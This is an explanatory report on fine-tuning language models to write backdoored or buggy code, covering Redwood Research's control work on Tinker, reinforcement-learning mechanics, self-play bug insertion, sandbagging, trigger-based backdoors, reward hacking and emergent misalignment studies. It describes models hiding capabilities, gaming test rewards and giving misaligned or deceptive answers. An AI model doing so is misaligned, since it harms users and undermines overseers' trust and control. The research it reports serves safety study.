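# Fine-tuning models to write backdoored code, and what it shows about capabilities a plain API does not reveal

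## What a plain API shows and what training access adds

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a particular task or behaviour. Companies use it to make a general model better at their own work. AI safety researchers also use it to make models write insecure or deliberately sabotaged code, which the models seldom or never produce before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning brings out a skill that no prompt had shown, testing with prompts alone understates what the model can do.

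One such project became public in October 2025. Eric Gan, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write backdoors into code. A backdoor here is a deliberate flaw that makes a program misbehave under a condition its author chose. Researchers use models trained this way as adversaries to test whether a safety measure catches them. Gan told WIRED that the training had drawn out capabilities that prompting the model through an API would not have revealed.

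Gan did the work on Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Tinker opened to a limited group of users on 1 October 2025. Thinking Machines named Redwood among four early users in its launch notice and described the project as reinforcement learning on "difficult AI control tasks". AI control is the study of safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against them. According to VentureBeat, Gan said he probably would not have pursued the project without Tinker, because spreading a training run over many machines had always been a barrier.

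The evidence behind Gan's remark is thin. He was a beta tester, and the work was at an early stage. Redwood Research disclosed in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that it got early access in return for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch notice. It does not appear to have published results from the project, such as how often the model wrote backdoors before and after fine-tuning. Nor does it appear to have reported how hard anyone first tried with prompts, which matters most because the remark compares training with prompting. The remark is best read as a practitioner's report, which other people's experiments can make more or less believable.

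### Weights, APIs and the steps between them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model has learned. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* distinguishes closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own computers, from open-weight models, whose developers publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

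An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A plain API to a language model accepts prompts and returns answers, but doesn't let the user change the model. Tinker is also an API, so Gan's contrast was between an interface that takes only prompts and one that also takes instructions for training.

Some forms of access fall between these extremes. Redwood Research compared Tinker, whose users write their own training method, with OpenAI's older fine-tuning services, where customers supply the training data and OpenAI applies its own method.

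| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain API | Send prompts and read answers | The weights and all control over training |
| Tuning service with a fixed method | Also supply training data | The weights and the training method |
| Low-level training API such as Tinker | Also write the training method, and download the trained additions to the model | The machines and the day-to-day running of them |
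| Downloaded weights | Run, train and inspect every part of the model | Nothing |

Qwen3-32B has public weights, so Gan could in principle have trained it on rented machines, without the kind of access in the third row. Tinker spared him the engineering work. The obstacle he described was skill and effort rather than permission, which matters for judging who else could do the same.

Tinker keeps its costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) explains that LoRA adds a fairly small number of new parameters to a model and trains only those. In the standard form, a large weight matrix W stays fixed, and the tuned model uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16, and A is 16 by 4,096, then W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B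 and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Sources disagree on whether LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, works as well as full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. SiliconANGLE notes that models tuned with LoRA often give poorer output than fully tuned ones, while Thinking Machines maintains that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the set-up is right. If a LoRA run fails to bring out an ability, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

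### Learning from examples and learning from scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. For a prompt x and an example answer made up of the word fragments y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the fragments. The sum is small when the model gives each fragment a high probability, given the prompt and the fragments before it.

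Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The trainer only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one. But the model must sometimes produce an answer worth rewarding without help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a study from Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge, lists this as one way training can miss an ability that a model has, since the model may never produce the good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can also miss an ability if there are too few examples or the model does not generalise from them to new problems.

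Both methods can raise test scores substantially. Thinking Machines collects customers' results on its product page, *Tinker*. The data company AfterQuery trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to work at a computer's command line. The untuned model passed 3.1% of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 13.5%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 17.0%. The search company Exa trained the far smaller Qwen3-4B to answer questions by linking several sources, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 83.9%. Qwen3-235B, an untuned model nearly sixty times the size, scored 77.4% with the same search tools.

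A seller chose these figures, and they don't establish whether training uncovered an existing ability or created a new one. They do show that a model's score before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to what it will do afterward.

### What can stand between a prompt and a model's best work

Refusals are the most familiar obstacle. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so a model may well refuse to write a backdoor. The tester then learns very little about whether the model could write one. Some developers also try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which such techniques often only hide a capability, and a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around the safety training, brings it back. People keep finding new jailbreaks, so testing with the known ones gives only a lower bound on what a model could be prompted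 to do.

A filter is a separate check that the provider runs on prompts or answers, and it can block a request that the model itself would have fulfilled. Similar safeguards hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when it investigated a 2026 break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that guardrails on Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help instead. Anyone who judged the closed models by those blocked requests would have mistaken a restriction for a lack of skill.

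A low score can also come from a poor prompt. Wording, layout and the way users describe themselves can all change the quality of an answer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who happens to choose a prompt that works badly has no easy way to know that a better one exists.

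If a model does something with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that turns up once in a thousand answers, a hundred attempts give a chance of about 9.5%, so most testers who tried a hundred times would conclude that the model never does it. Researchers apply the same idea to test questions with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reinforcement learning can make such rare successes common, provided that they turn up in the samples at all.

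All of these obstacles can arise without anyone intending to deceive a tester. A developer might also deliberately hide a model's abilities from an auditor, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model might underperform on a test of its own accord. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for performing below one's real ability on a test.

The last obstacle is that a tester with only a plain API can rephrase prompts, retry and sample more, but cannot train the model or look at its internal workings. Greenblatt and colleagues note that even training access does not help a tester estimate what a model would gain from tools, or from the surrounding software that lets it act over many steps.

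### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. To say when elicitation has failed, we need a notion of ability that is separate from what a model happens to do. Greenblatt and colleagues offer an informal one and say they know of no rigorous account.

A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes any prompt that supplies the ability itself. For example, if the task is translating single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to answer as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

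A capability is hidden from someone if a prompt exists that would reveal it and that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the developer, or hidden from both but known to a stranger who found the right wording. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because the prompt that would reveal it may be hard to find.

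Both terms differ from propensity, which is how often a model does something without being trained or told to. An engineer who asks a model for ordinary programs and finds no backdoors has measured its propensity to write backdoors, but has learned little about how well it would write one if it tried.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their definition that matters for Gan's case. Because the definition rests on prompts, it covers what a person could exploit through a plain API, but not what someone with the weights or training access could easily bring out by fine-tuning. Gan's model may have had the skill all along and needed only a prompt that nobody had tried. It may have had most of the parts, which no prompt could assemble but a modest amount of training could. Or the training may have taught it something new. Gan's remark fits the first two readings better than the third,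 but the public facts do not settle the question. For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, the second possibility is as serious as the first, and a test through a plain API would miss it because the test uses only prompts.

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Researchers on this subject use "backdoor" in two senses. Gan's model wrote backdoors in the older sense, from computer security, which means a flaw in a program. For example, a login system might admit anyone who types a certain phrase. The condition is part of the program's text, so a reviewer might find it by reading the code, and the flaw goes on working long after the model that wrote it is gone. Here, "code backdoor" means a flaw of this kind. "Insecure code" is a wider category that covers any code with a security flaw, including the many flaws that nobody intended.

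In machine learning, a backdoor is usually in the model itself, which behaves normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. Greenblatt and colleagues describe the usual case, in which a malicious actor plants the trigger covertly, often by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. The condition is then spread through the model's weights, so no one can read it as they could a line of code. This report calls such a model a triggered model.

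A model can both respond to a trigger and write code backdoors. A researcher could train a model to write sound code when the prompt gives one year as the current date, and exploitable code when it gives the next. Here the date is the trigger, and the exploitable code contains a backdoor if its flaws stay inactive until some condition is met. But a model can also write code backdoors whenever someone asks, without a trigger, and a triggered model may do something unrelated to code.

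### Which models outsiders could train by late 2026

Qwen3-32B was a mid-sized choice even in 2025, and much larger models soon became available for the same kind of fine-tuning. Tinker started with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026). On 12 December 2025 it dropped its waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement called it the largest model in the line-up so far. Anyone who signed up could then train a model about thirty times the size of Gan's. That ratio overstates the difference somewhat, because Kimi K2 uses only some of its parameters for any given piece of text, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them.

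Thinking Machines then released its own 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) confirmed that users could download the full weights and fine-tune the model on Tinker. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, followed on 30 July on the same terms. By mid-October the company had added more than 20 models to Tinker since the launch, including models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and GPT-OSS families. Several were available there on the day they were released.

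A company can offer training access to a model before releasing its weights. When Inkling 2 Small appeared on 5 November 2026, customers could fine-tune it on Tinker, but its weights were still closed and customers could not yet download what they had trained. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that the company intended to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety checks. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published that summer, gives the main reason for such staged releases, which is that nobody can take published weights back.

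During such a stage, the provider can still monitor what customers train and can withdraw the model. It is uncertain how much this monitoring would catch. In 2025, Redwood Research raised the possibility that someone could use a training API to instil bad behaviour without its monitors noticing, and wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could prevent or detect this.

The models open to this kind of training are not far behind the best closed models at some programming work. Thinking Machines reports a test in which models had ten hours to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. On average, Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25 of the 69 tasks and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, solved 55.75, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

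## How reinforcement learning trains a model to write flawed code

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write flawed code by the same procedure that trains it to write good code, with only the scoring changed. If programs that fail in some specified way score highest, the model gets better at writing programs that fail that way.

Gan's run has no known published results, but Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a partly similar project in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (SWE stands for software engineering). They trained a single model both to insert bugs into programs and to repair them.

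### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of tasks. In programming, a task usually consists of an instruction and unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on known inputs and check the output. The model writes several answers to each task. The answers differ because the model picks each word fragment, or token, at random according to the probabilities it computes.

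Another program then runs the tests on every answer, in an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, and turns the results into a number called the reward. In the simplest scheme, an answer gets 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A researcher who wants broken programs can reward failing the tests instead. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) accepts a bug as valid only if the program still runs and fails at least one test.

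At the end of each step, the training software updates the weights. For each answer, it calculates how a small change to each trainable weight would affect that answer's probability. These results make up the gradient, which the software uses to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The updated model then answers the next batch of tasks, and the cycle repeats, often for a hundred steps or more.

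### From rewards to advantages

The software still needs a rule for how hard to push each answer up or down. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

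The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second model to estimate the expected reward, and this model is typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

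If a model writes 16 answers and only one succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, each success would have got +1 and each failure −1. A lone success therefore gets nearly four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, which is why reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common fairly quickly.

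In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one line of a long program earned the reward, the other lines get the same credit. Training distinguishes the line that mattered from the lines around it only over many answers.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a good answer, or lowering it by more than 20% in a bad one, does not increase the objective further. A second term penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

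That penalty pulls the model back toward what it used to write, so it can hinder training when the target is something the original model seldom did. Some researchers leave it out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which also trains models on mathematics, drops it to encourage exploration.

### When success is too rare to learn from

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards from that group then don't change the model, whether all the answers failed or all succeeded. How often this happens depends on the size of the group and on how often the model succeeds before training. If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of n answers has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one success.

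| Success rate before training | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

If a model succeeds once in 100 tries and the trainer samples its answers in groups of 16, about one group in seven will contain a success. If the first updates raise the success rate to 5%, more than half of the groups will contain a success, so learning tends to speed up once it has started. At one success in 10,000 tries, the trainer needs about 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to find one success to reward. A trainer who stopped after 300 groups would have a 62% chance of having seen no successes. In that case, the reward would have stayed flat, and the trainer might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task.

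*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, which helps, but each extra answer takes more computing time. Training on whole software projects takes much longer per answer, and researchers there often use far smaller groups. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 63 groups of four attempts to repair bugs that a model had inserted. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in three. Only 13 groups had mixed results, so the other 50 groups (79.4%) had no difference in outcome for the model to learn from.

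One remedy is to discard the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This filtering makes each update more informative but cannot produce successes that the model never sampled. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates these variants through the group's standard deviation, which is zero exactly when the group is uniform.

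Another remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues gave the 47 failed tasks to a stronger model, which solved 17 of them at least once in four tries. They then trained the weaker model on some of the stronger model's repairs for 12 steps. They checked five tasks that the weaker model had failed on every try before this training. Afterward, it solved three of them on some tries but not others, which made reinforcement learning possible on those three. Five tasks are too few to say how often this works.

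Partial credit can also give two failed repairs different scores. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a repair for passing every test, for the share of failing tests it fixes, and for the share of passing tests it keeps passing. A repair that changes nothing gets full marks on the third part, so the weights on the three parts need to be chosen carefully.

An untuned model almost never inserts a bug on purpose when someone asks for an ordinary program, so reinforcement learning has few deliberate bugs to reward. Asking the model for a bug may be enough to solve this. Wei and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both do so, and valid bugs appear early enough in training to be rewarded. A request helps less if the model refuses it, or if the task needs a skill that the model seldom manages to use.

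### What the trainer supplies and what a service runs

The trainer has to choose the tasks, write the reward and decide the order of the steps. The rest is mostly running a very large model on many processors, most of which generate answers. Wei and colleagues typically used 512 high-end graphics processors for one training run, 448 to generate answers and 64 to update the weights.

LoRA reduces the memory needed for the updating part, because it trains only the small matrices added to the model. For each trainable weight, a standard optimiser stores a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square. With LoRA, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it stores these only for the added matrices, which accounts for most of the memory saved. *LoRA* (2021), which proposed the method, reports that it cut the number of trainable parameters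 in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, but memory use by a factor of only three. Memory use fell less because the frozen weights must stay in memory for the model to compute its answers.

A training service gains something else from LoRA. Customers leave the base model unchanged and train only their own small additions, so Thinking Machines can run many customers' jobs on one pool of processors. Its Tinker service divides a reinforcement-learning step as follows:

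1. The user's code sends a batch of prompts, and Tinker's machines generate the answers (a command called `sample`).
2. The user's code scores the answers and sends them back as training data. Tinker computes the gradients without yet changing any weights (`forward_backward`).
3. Tinker applies the gradients to the trainable weights (`optim_step`).
4. The user's code can have Tinker save the current state, so that the run can resume later (`save_state`).
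5. The user's code tells Tinker to generate the next answers with the updated weights, and the loop starts again.

The user's code scores the model's answers. Tinker receives the text and the scores, but it does not need to receive the tests or the rule that produced the scores. A provider would have to infer whether a customer was rewarding insecure code from the prompts, answers and scores.

If a processor fails partway through a run, Thinking Machines moves the work to another one while the user's program waits. The company acknowledges that good results in reinforcement learning still depend on getting many details right, so it publishes worked examples of common methods. Redwood Research expected Tinker to make such experiments substantially easier and to lead to more safety papers that use reinforcement learning on big models.

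### One model that inserts bugs and repairs them

Self-Play SWE-RL starts from Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model, as it was before its main round of reinforcement learning. The same weights are used for two roles, depending on the prompt. The model trains on real software projects, each packaged with the other software it needs to run. Wei and colleagues give the model no bug reports and do not tell it how to run a project's tests.

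In the first role, the model inserts a bug. It explores the project with a command line and an editor, works out how to run the tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail. It then submits the change, a script that runs the tests, and a set of tests that define the behaviour a repair must restore.

Automatic checks accept a submission only if enough tests pass on the original code, enough of those tests fail after the change, and the change affects a minimum number of files. The checking program also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file does not make any failing test pass, that file was not contributing to the bug, and the program rejects the submission.

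In the second role, the model gets the broken project and the tests it must satisfy. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fail. A failed repair can become a new bug for the model to fix, because it resembles the bugs programmers introduce while editing. Wei and colleagues stop after one round to avoid near-duplicates.

The reward for inserting a bug depends on the solve rate s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

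- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1

With eight repair attempts, a bug that the model fixes once earns a reward of 0.775, one that it fixes four times earns 0.1, and one that it fixes seven times earns −0.575. The reward is highest for bugs that the model can fix but usually doesn't. Aiming for a solve rate barely above zero would be risky, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the true chance of repair is 5%, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, and the bug earns the penalty for being unsolvable. According to Wei and colleagues, bugs with a solve rate of around 0.2 earn the highest reward on average.

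The results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues dropped this formula and rewarded the bug-inserting role only for passing the automatic checks. They suspect that the model can't learn enough from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. The prompt's instructions had a clearer effect. When told simply to insert a bug, the model tended to change one value on one line, and it learned little from repairing such bugs. Prompting for larger changes to the code produced more useful bugs.

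Wei and colleagues judged success by how well the model repaired software, so their results don't directly show whether the model got better at breaking it. Choi and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They had one saved version of the repairer try to fix bugs from successive versions of the bug generator. Its repair rate fell as the generator trained, so reinforcement learning had made the generator better at writing bugs that this repairer could not fix.

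That result is relevant to Gan's project but concerns a different skill. The bugs were in short Python functions, and the repairer knew each function had a bug and could see which tests failed. Neither study trained a model to write code backdoors or measured whether the bugs made a program insecure.

### How well the gains held up

Wei and colleagues tested the trained model on two collections of real software problems, in which the model must resolve issues described in ordinary language. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-bench Pro, although it had seen no such descriptions during this training. It also stayed ahead of a comparison model that learned from human-written issue descriptions and ready-made tests, using the same settings and projects.

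The gain on SWE-bench Verified is much larger than the measurement noise, which Wei and colleagues put at a standard error of around 2%. Two groups later tested versions of the method as baselines for their own methods and got smaller improvements.

| Who ran Self-Play SWE-RL | Starting model | Test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 10.4 |
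| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32B | SWE-bench Pro | 7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 4.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-bench Pro | 1.4 |

Xiao and colleagues' own method gained 7.8 points over the starting model and finished 3.4 points ahead of Self-Play SWE-RL, so Self-Play SWE-RL gained 4.4 points. In the run by Liang and colleagues, the score rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. That gain is hard to tell from noise, because repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about 1.3 points.

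These runs used other models and different versions of the method, so they are not exact replications. Liang and colleagues generated all their bugs from just 101 source issues. Wei and colleagues started with a model that had not been through its main reinforcement learning, which may have left more room to improve. It seems that the method can work, but that its gains depend heavily on the starting model and the scale of the run.

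Both later groups did better by choosing training tasks more carefully. Xiao and colleagues list the recurring mistakes and successful repair patterns in the model's past attempts, then generate new tasks from that list. After three rounds, their model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Liang and colleagues select tasks on which a second model succeeds more often than the one being trained, and their model reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. The second model need not be stronger overall. In one experiment it solved slightly fewer problems than the model being trained, but it solved different ones, and after training that model solved more than either had before.

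### Code that scores well without doing what was meant

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score that only approximates what the researcher wants. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for every other year passes all three. It earns the same reward as a correct program, so training does not favour the correct one. If the flawed program is easier to find, the model will probably learn to write that instead.

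Wei and colleagues had to close several loopholes that could let a model pass the tests without working out the repair. A model that can edit a project's tests could make them pass without repairing anything, so the researchers restore the original test files before scoring each repair. A model could also look up the correct code in the project's history, as other researchers had found agents could do in a similar evaluation, so Wei and colleagues delete the history before the repair begins.

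The bug-inserting role can exploit its reward too. Wei and colleagues point out that if the model controls the tests, it could write one that passes at random about a fifth of the time, whatever the code does. The solve rate would then stay near the value that earns the most reward indefinitely, and the repairing role would learn nothing. A model with less freedom could still settle on one narrow kind of difficulty. For example, if the repairing role struggles with long multiplication, the bug-inserting role can keep adding digits and never set a different kind of problem. These arguments are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report seeing either behavior. They recommend basing the tasks on varied real code and keeping the bug-inserting role close to its initial instructions.

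Choi and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem. They rewarded the generator for bugs that broke the tests and were neither too easy nor too hard to fix, without checking whether they resembled bugs found in practice. During training, the generator increasingly produced odd bugs that met these criteria. The repairer kept getting better at fixing those, but its performance on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. Tying the training to a small set of realistic bugs raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 36.1%.

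A model trained to write flawed code can also earn rewards without doing what the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher rewards a model whenever an automatic scanner reports a vulnerability in its programs. The model could learn to put a pattern that the scanner flags in a part of the program that never runs. Its score would rise even though its programs were no less secure than before, and anyone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the model had shown it could write insecure programs.

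A model rewarded only for passing tests may also write code with security flaws that the tests don't cover. Liang and colleagues warn that passing tests does not guarantee that a repair is correct or secure. To find out which skill a training run has produced, researchers need to read a sample of the code and run it through checks that weren't used in the reward.

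## What else changes when a model is trained on insecure code

Training a model on insecure code can change how it answers questions that have nothing to do with code. Some models trained this way have recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The answers are "misaligned" because they conflict with human values or with what the developer intended, and the effect is "emergent" because it barely appears in weaker models.

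The effect makes it harder to compare a model like Gan's with the original. If the tuned model does something new, the cause may be its new coding skill or another change caused by the training.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

The finding first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests that did not mention security, each paired with an example answer. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any warning to the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but then lets everyone on the machine change the copy.

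The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the tuned version did so on more than 80% of test requests. Betley and colleagues then asked both models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%.

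More capable models showed a stronger effect. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. In their supplement, Betley and colleagues report almost no misalignment in the smaller GPT-4o-mini, very low levels in the older GPT-3.5, and less in small open models than in OpenAI's large ones.

The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often the effect would appear on questions that weren't selected for it.

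### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on thousands of code-only answers does not by itself explain the effect.

In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a security class. Again, the broad misalignment did not appear, so the flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. They infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. A programmer who gives a teacher a flawed example is helping, unlike one who slips the same flaw into a customer's program.

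"Emergent Misalignment" also compares the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, which did comply but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet volunteered harmful advice in reply to harmless ones. Their misalignment therefore can't be explained just by a weaker tendency to refuse.

Finally, the researchers trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger. The same weights produced both kinds of answer, so the training had not simply damaged the model overall. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model.

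Beyond the eight questions, insecure-code models also did markedly worse than the controls on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which measures how often it breaks ethical norms in social situations. They were also more likely to deceive.

### Scores instead of example answers

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by another model. The tuned model may have merely copied traces of a badly behaved author in those answers. Researchers can test this with reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers.

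In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran that test on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They had a language model grade answers to tasks in code, health, law and car maintenance, rewarding inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on, with significant levels in many of the domains, so the effect does not require example answers. A score holds far less information than a written answer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the training taps into something the model already represents.

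These models also became less coherent later in training. To avoid counting nonsense as malicious, the researchers evaluated the last saved version in which less than 5% of answers were incoherent.

Wang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning runs on a "helpful-only" o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data, and it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In a similar comparison using supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, which can reward only what that model already writes.

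Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, with 6,000 examples in each, and every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. When they instead trained it on 6,000 vulnerable functions written by human programmers, misaligned answers appeared only alongside incoherent ones and fell below 1% once the researchers limited incoherence. It is unclear how often ordinary faulty code would have the same effect as the synthetic examples.

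### The features behind the effect

While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates each activation h as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The constant b is the same for every activation, and almost all the f values are zero. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, then searched for the features behind the misalignment:

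1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after training on bad data and recorded how much each feature's average strength had risen.
2. They kept 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They added each of these directions to the activations of the original model, a technique called steering, and checked whether the answers became misaligned.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and confirmed that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
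5. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Among the models they examined, its increase after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

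Before it was rewarded for bad answers, the reasoning model o3-mini often described its role as that of ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona or named a well-known jailbreak character.

The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. It became substantially stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. For code, the score became noticeable only when about 75% of the examples were insecure.

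### How little training reversed it

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps. The paper's totals for the number of examples needed range from 120 to 200, a small fraction of the original 6,000.

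Those scores make the reversal look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on health advice suppressed most of the misbehaviour but less of the coding habit, and that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

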